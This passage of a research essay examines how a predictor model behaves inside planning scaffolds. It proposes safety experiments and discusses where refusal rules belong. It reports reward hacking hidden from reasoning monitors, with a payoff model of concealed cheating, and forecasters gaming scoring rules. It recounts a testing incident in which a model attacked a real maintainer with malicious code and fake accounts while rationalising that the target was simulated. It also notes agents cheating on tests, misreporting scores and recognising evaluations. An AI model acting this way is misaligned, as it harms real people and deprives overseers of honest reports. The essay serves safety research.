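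Memory may be an important part of that benefit. *Harness Engineering* (2026) cites an experiment in which long-term memory raised a model's success rate by 5.6 percentage points and tools raised it by 3.3, while changing the system prompt alone lowered it by 2.3. Even the maintenance program has a simple form of memory.

A model can also behave differently in two scaffolds while earning similar average scores. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Opus 4.5 scored 82.1 per cent in each of two scaffolds, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. A safety test in one scaffold may therefore miss failures that would occur in another.

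### Why these results apply only partly to Q

These recent studies used models already trained to carry out tasks and use tools, so the results show what a scaffold adds to a model that can already act. Q would need a second model to suggest actions, and poor suggestions would limit the system however good Q's estimates were.

Training to act also creates habits that Q might not have. METR saw GPT-5 offer more help to a user who wasn't there, and saw Opus 4.5 follow a four-step plan to the end before realising that its solution wasn't very good. Q might avoid such mistakes because it would estimate each option afresh. But it might also lack useful skills, such as recovering from errors, that other models learned through practice. The studies mostly measure success, so they provide little evidence about how much harm an equally successful predictor would do.

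### An experiment that would help decide

Researchers could take two copies of the same base model, train one by reinforcement learning on the results of long tasks, and train the other only to estimate probabilities from a fixed dataset. Both would then score the same suggested actions in the same loop, with the same tools and goals.

The two copies would have to succeed equally often, because a bad planner can look safe just by failing. If the predictor needed more computation to reach the same success rate, the experiment would also test the commenter's worry that extra computation brings back agency.

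Parts of the new experiment already exist. *Social World Models* (2025) describes a system in which one language model predicts the result of an action and another uses the prediction to revise the action. That system predicts only one step ahead, so the new experiment should also test longer searches. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) describes a way to measure a model's predictions and its choice of actions at the same 710 points in simulated household tasks.

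The researchers would then make four comparisons.

- **Careless goals.** They would count harmful side effects when the scaffold's goal leaves out something important.
- **No goal.** They would let the scaffold choose without regard to the scores, and check whether either model's estimates still favoured particular outcomes.
- **Reversed choices.** They would tell each model that the program will carry out the action with the lowest score. An honest estimate should stay the same, because every query already specifies the action.
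- **Interference.** They would block an action halfway through and record whether the system tried to get round the block.

If MacDermott is right, reversing the choices should change the trained agent's estimates but not the predictor's. If Raymond D is right that the distinction offers little protection, the two systems should do about equal harm when they have the same careless goal. Both results could occur, and a provider would then have good reason to trust Q's answers more than an agent's but apply the same limits to any loop built around either.

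The experiment would need about 430 runs of each system to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between harm rates of 10 per cent and 5 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Researchers would also have to repeat it with models of several sizes, because Raymond D's main doubt is about superhuman predictors. If the predictor's advantage shrank as the models became more capable, that doubt would look much stronger.

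## Training the behaviour and testing it

Developers have to build their preferred response into the system and check that it works. For example, a rule might allow a program to get help switching off access checks only if an engineer will approve the repair. Developers could train Q to follow this rule, train a separate classifier to screen each query before it reaches Q, or write the rule as ordinary code in the scaffold.

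### Three places for the behaviour

To put the rule in Q's weights, developers would collect queries, label each one "answer" or "decline", and train Q on the labelled queries. Correct labels are easy to get if the developers generate the queries themselves by running a maintenance program, because they then know that a program sent them. But each of those queries needs to be paired with one in which an engineer asks about the same repair and gives the same facts. Otherwise, Q might learn to decline whenever it sees a timestamp. The examples also have to cover many scaffolds, including harmless ones like the program that plans a weekend in Porto.

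This option fits LawZero's design badly, because it pulls Q away from the honest posterior and, if the labels reflect expected harm, breaks consequence-invariance. The failures would also be hard to see, because nobody can read the learned rule out of the network. The training may also change answers the developers meant to leave alone. For example, Q might give lower numbers for risky repairs in general, which would make a guardrail that relies on those numbers worse.

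A separate gate needs the same pairs of queries, but it can also use information that Q never receives, such as the account's earlier queries and their timing. Q's training doesn't change. A gate may not meet Bengio and colleagues' requirement that choices outside Q follow explicit, audited criteria, since a trained gate is no easier to read than Q. An auditor could perhaps approve one fixed version based on a fixed set of tests. Rewarding the gate for what happens after its decisions would be a bad idea, because it would give another component an incentive to influence outcomes.

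Gates fail by missing queries from unfamiliar scaffolds and by blocking engineers whose queries look like a program's. An attacker can also try different wordings until one gets through. If a gate catches every one of n planner queries in a test, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its miss rate is about 3/n. A provider that wants to claim fewer than one miss in 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 queries without a miss, and the claim covers only queries like those in the test.

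Fixed rules need no training data, only recorded cases to test them on. One rule might stop the maintenance program from changing access checks without a code from the engineer on duty. Another might send Q a query about leaks whenever the program sends one about a repair. Such rules are fully compatible with consequence-invariant training because they don't change Q and an auditor can read them. They fail by being too literal. For example, a rule about access checks doesn't cover opening a firewall port, which might expose the same data. But an engineer who investigates a resulting leak can find the gap and add a rule to cover it.

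Fixed rules are the best of the three options for dangers that people can name in advance. A gate makes sense as an extra layer for dangers the rules miss. Training the behaviour into Q would make Q's answers less useful to the other layers, and recent work on penalties suggests another reason not to do it.

### When a penalty hides the behaviour

Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking, which means earning a high score without properly doing the task, to a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses the effect in a small training run that wasn't part of any production model, and Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

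During training, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at roughly the same rate, which is evidence that the penalty caused the change.

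If the 26 per cent figure refers to the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks would have gone from 11 to about 46, and openly discussed ones from 89 to 80. Anyone who counted only hacking terms would have seen a large improvement while the model was cheating more. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the episode to explain why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

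A simple model by Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, shows when to expect this. Cheating that escapes a penalty earns v and costs k, and concealing it costs a further c. A monitor detects open cheating with probability d₀ and concealed cheating with probability d₁, and a detected cheat loses its reward with probability p. The two kinds of cheating then pay

open: v(1 − p·d₀) − k

concealed: v(1 − p·d₁) − c − k.

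This example uses v = 1, k = 0.05, c = 0.10, d₀ = 0.8 and d₁ = 0.2. With no penalty (p = 0), open cheating yields 0.95 and concealed cheating 0.85, so the model has no reason to conceal its cheating. When the penalty is certain (p = 1), open cheating yields 0.15 and concealed cheating 0.65. Honest work yields 1 minus the effort required, so it is still the best option when that effort is below 0.35. On an impossible task, giving up yields 0, so concealed cheating is the best option.

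Hochberg also considers rewarding the model for reporting that it can't do a task. With these numbers, the reward would have to be at least 0.65 to stop the model from cheating on impossible tasks. But then the model would also do better by giving up on any solvable task that takes more than 0.35 in effort. A developer who rewarded refusals too much could likewise end up with a model that refuses work it could do safely. Removing the reward for cheating (v = 0) avoids both problems, though it requires a way to tell real successes from fake ones.

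Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, adds that a model may learn to follow safety rules only in situations that resemble its safety training. More training could then make it less safe by making it better at avoiding the monitor. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) provides some evidence that training on reward can encourage misbehaviour. In one task, training on task reward made a model do more real work but also use resources without permission far more often. In another, the model's reported score rose almost to the maximum while its actual progress on repairs declined.

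All this applies less to Q, which has no task reward. But developers would create a mild version of the problem if they kept Q's accuracy objective and added a penalty for answering planners. Q would then score best by answering accurately whenever the penalty's detector failed to recognise a planner. Its refusals would look reliable in every scaffold where the detector worked, but might fail in a customer's scaffold.

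### Why a planner's results should not train the predictor

A developer might also want to improve Q by scoring it on how its plans turn out. Every repair gives the maintenance program a forecast and a result that could be used for training, but the forecasts determine which results anyone sees. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm analysed this problem in 2010 in their work on decision markets, where people use experts' forecasts to choose between actions.

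Suppose action A succeeds 50 per cent of the time and action B 10 per cent. The user takes the action with the higher forecast and scores the forecaster by squared error on that action alone. An honest forecast p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p).

| Forecast | Action taken | Expected squared error | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 50%, B 10% (honest) | A | 0.25 | 50% |
| A 5%, B 10% (false for A) | B | 0.09 | 10% |

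The lie has a lower error, so it scores better. Nobody takes action A, so nobody finds out that its forecast was wrong. The user gets a fifth of the success rate, and the forecaster still looks well calibrated.

In the database case, honest forecasts lead the program to switch off the access checks, with an expected error of 0.93 × 0.07, or about 0.065. Suppose the program had a fourth option, to wait, with a 1 per cent chance of success. A predictor that rated every repair below 1 per cent would make the program wait, and the predictor's expected error would fall to about 0.01. So if LawZero trained several versions of Q and kept the one with the smallest error in use, it might keep a version that leaves databases down.

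Selection alone can produce this, even if no version intends it. A milder form appears even without selection. If a predictor happens to start with a mistaken forecast of 5 per cent for A, the user keeps taking B, so no result ever corrects the forecast.

LawZero avoids the incentive by training Q on a fixed dataset. The dataset already records what happened after A and B, and giving A a low number doesn't remove its records, so a false forecast for A only increases the loss. Results from a loop can still become ordinary evidence for a later model, but they may include few results for actions that the earlier Q rated poorly. An honest posterior should be uncertain about those actions rather than confident that they would fail.

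### Three repairs and what they cost

People who pay human forecasters can't always use old records, so economists and computer scientists have looked for ways to reward honest forecasting when forecasts determine decisions.

The user can choose at random, for example by taking the action with the higher forecast 95 per cent of the time and the other action 5 per cent of the time. This isn't enough by itself, because the lie still has a lower average error than the honest forecasts, about 0.11 compared with 0.24. The user also has to divide each error by the probability of taking that action, so that a result from the rare choice counts 20 times and one from the common choice about 1.05 times. The expected score then includes the errors of both forecasts in full, whichever action the user favours. It is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34 for the honest forecasts and 0.4525 + 0.09 = 0.5425 for the lie, so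 the honest forecasts now have the lower expected error.

The drawback is that the user must sometimes take an action that looks bad. In the example, the success rate falls from 50 to 48 per cent, which many users would accept. For the database, the user might have to switch off the access checks one time in 20 even when Q predicts a leak, which alone would add 3 percentage points to the leak risk. The heavy weights also make the scores noisy, so the user needs many more trials to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one.

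A decision scoring rule, which rewards the forecaster partly for the outcome, needs no random choices. One simple rule awards a point for success and subtracts the squared error. An honest forecast leads to A and an expected score of 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25. The lie leads to B and an expected score of 0.10 − 0.09 = 0.01. But the forecaster has no particular reason to be accurate about B, since any number below 50 per cent leads to the same choice and the same score. More seriously for LawZero, the forecaster scores higher when the plan succeeds, which gives it the stake in the outcome that Q's training is supposed to avoid.

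The remaining option is to make two forecasters with the same information compete. Each predicts the outcome of both actions, and the user takes the action that receives the highest forecast from either. Each forecaster's score is its rival's squared error minus its own, so both score zero if both are honest. If one falsely reports A at 5 per cent while the other honestly reports 50, the user still takes A, and the liar loses 0.2025 points on average. Joint lying is also unstable, because either forecaster can gain the same amount by telling the truth about A.

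This takes twice the computation, and it depends on the rivals being independent. Two copies of one model will share blind spots and might find a way to collude. The details of the contest also matter. Othman and Sandholm showed that if experts take turns updating a shared forecast and the user always takes the highest-rated action, no scoring rule makes honest reporting the best strategy for experts who consider only their next report.

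These repairs could help a company that pays human experts for advice. They don't make it safe for LawZero to train Q on its own plans, because they all reward a deployed forecaster according to what happens after it makes a forecast. For instance, randomisation removes the incentive to influence which action is chosen, but not the incentive to make a forecast come true in some other way.

### A paired test

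To test how a predictor behaves as a planner, researchers could give it the same questions in two settings. In the plain setting, an engineer asks how likely the database is to be running by morning if someone restores a backup. In the scaffold setting, a working maintenance program sends the same question and acts on the answer. They would run each setting with and without a guardrail, for a total of four conditions.

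Both questions in a pair must contain the same evidence, because an honest predictor should answer differently if the evidence differs. Researchers could run the program on a simulated server, record each query, and rewrite it as an engineer might type it, keeping the log of earlier actions and the marks that show they were interventions. A second person would check that no facts had changed. The researchers would also write two plain versions of some questions to find out how much wording alone affects the answers.

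The tasks with tempting shortcuts that Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan built are a good template for the new test. Each task had a safe route as well as the shortcut, and the agent could complete every task before they added the shortcut, so a failure is less likely to reflect lack of ability. The new test would also need harmless tasks to measure unnecessary refusals.

Researchers would then measure five things.

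- **Change in the answers.** They would compare each pair in log-odds. A fall from 0.93 to 0.85 is a change of 0.85, for example. Random differences matter less than a consistent shift towards one outcome.
- **Calibration.** Events that Q rates at 80 per cent should happen about 80 per cent of the time in both settings. On a simulated server, researchers can restore a saved copy and try every repair, including those the program rejected, so no forecast escapes checking.
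- **Rates of declining.** They would count how often the person and the program get no answer.
- **False refusals.** They would count refusals of harmless questions separately for people and programs.
- **Harm in completed tasks.** They would inspect the server afterwards for leaked data or changed permissions, without relying on the system's own account. They would also record successes and half-finished repairs, since a system that does nothing rarely leaks anything.

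The measurement of harm needs the most runs. As in the experiment that compares a predictor with a trained agent, researchers would want to detect a fall from p₁ = 10 per cent to p₂ = 5 per cent. The number of trials they need in each condition is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 sets the 5 per cent significance level and 0.84 the 80 per cent chance of detection. This gives just over 430, and a slightly more careful version of the formula gives about 435. By the same reckoning, the 45 tasks in the study by Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan could reliably have detected only a drop from 38 to about 13 per cent.

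Running each task both with and without the guardrail can reduce the number of tasks needed. If the guardrail prevented harm in 6 per cent of tasks and caused it in 1 per cent, about 220 tasks would be enough. Researchers can't know those percentages in advance, so planning for 435 is safer.

### What the results would mean

The views about how Q should respond make different predictions about this test.

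| Result | View it would support |
|---|---|
| Answers match in both settings, and harm is low even without a guardrail | Answer as usual |
| Answers match, and the guardrail greatly reduces harm with few false refusals | Withhold harmful answers |
| Harm falls mainly when each answer comes with forecasts of side effects | Give forecasts instead of plans |
| Q declines unsupervised programs, seldom refuses people, and leaves few repairs half finished | Recognise planner use and decline |
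| Harm stays high with every safeguard | Restrict access |

For the forecasting view, the test needs an extra condition in which the scaffold attaches side effects to every answer and the program accounts for them. Testing the view that Q should decline requires a version of Q, or a gate, trained to decline.

A consistent change in Q's answers inside the scaffold would be the most damaging result, because guardrails and side-effect forecasts both depend on Q answering honestly. It would strengthen the case for restricting access until developers understood the cause. Even if Q's answers matched perfectly inside and outside the scaffold, that wouldn't make a carelessly specified goal safe.

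Nobody has run this test on Q, because LawZero hasn't announced a trained version. Researchers could start with an existing language model that returns probabilities. That would help them improve the test, but they would learn less about a model trained LawZero's way.

### A similar experiment at the UK AI Security Institute

After a security incident during its own testing, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, compared what models say about an action with what they do during a task. In July 2026, the institute was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or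 organisations in nine of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with simulated tools. They stopped the record just before the model submitted its code, then edited the model's summary of the work so far. Up to 16 edits added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the model was on the real internet. The researchers then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

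After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but even with all 16 edits it still attacked in every sample. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. For some of them, this gap between what they said and what they did depended on how the researchers worded the question.

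A safety test made up only of questions would therefore have given a badly misleading picture of Mythos 5, which is the best available reason to include a working scaffold in the paired test. The Mythos 5 experiment differs somewhat from the paired test because it compares a statement with an action rather than two estimates, and its models had all learned to carry out tasks. But the maintenance program has a similar gap, since it acts without using the information Q could provide about leaks. An engineer can fix the program by adding a query and a rule for using the answer, but nobody knows exactly which part of Mythos 5 to fix.

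The model's explanations were unreliable too. Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, though many human programmers keep such files. In all the clearly invalid justifications that Järviniemi and colleagues found, the model was arguing that the target was simulated, a conclusion that allowed it to continue. They interpret this as motivated reasoning. A monitor that trusted such explanations could easily approve the attack, so it is a good idea to judge harm from the state of the server.

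Direct instructions worked much better than facts. When the researchers also added a section to the summary that said "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 attacked in only 3 of 25 samples (12 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 3 to 31 per cent). *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) found an even larger effect in coding agents that faced a test contradicting their specification. Five of seven models had cheated in 88 per cent of the matching episodes. After the researchers added one sentence about which instruction had priority, no model cheated in 280 episodes, and the agent reported the conflict in 279.

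These results are encouraging for anyone writing a scaffold, because stating a rule outright takes almost no effort. But an attack rate of 12 per cent is far too high for a dangerous action, so the scaffold should also remove the permission. For the database, that means telling the program to leave the access checks alone and making sure it can't change them.

Later Anthropic models did much better, for reasons that remain uncertain. In a larger set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of samples, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent, and Opus 5.5 in none. However, the newer models were much more likely to recognise that their alignment was being tested than Mythos 5, which mentioned that possibility in only 2 per cent of samples. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

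The paired test could check for this by stating in some queries that the server is simulated and in others that it is real. An honest Q should give the same estimates either way, unless the simulation would make a repair more or less likely to work. If Q rated leaks as more likely only when it had evidence of a test, this would show that it was tailoring its answers to the examiner.
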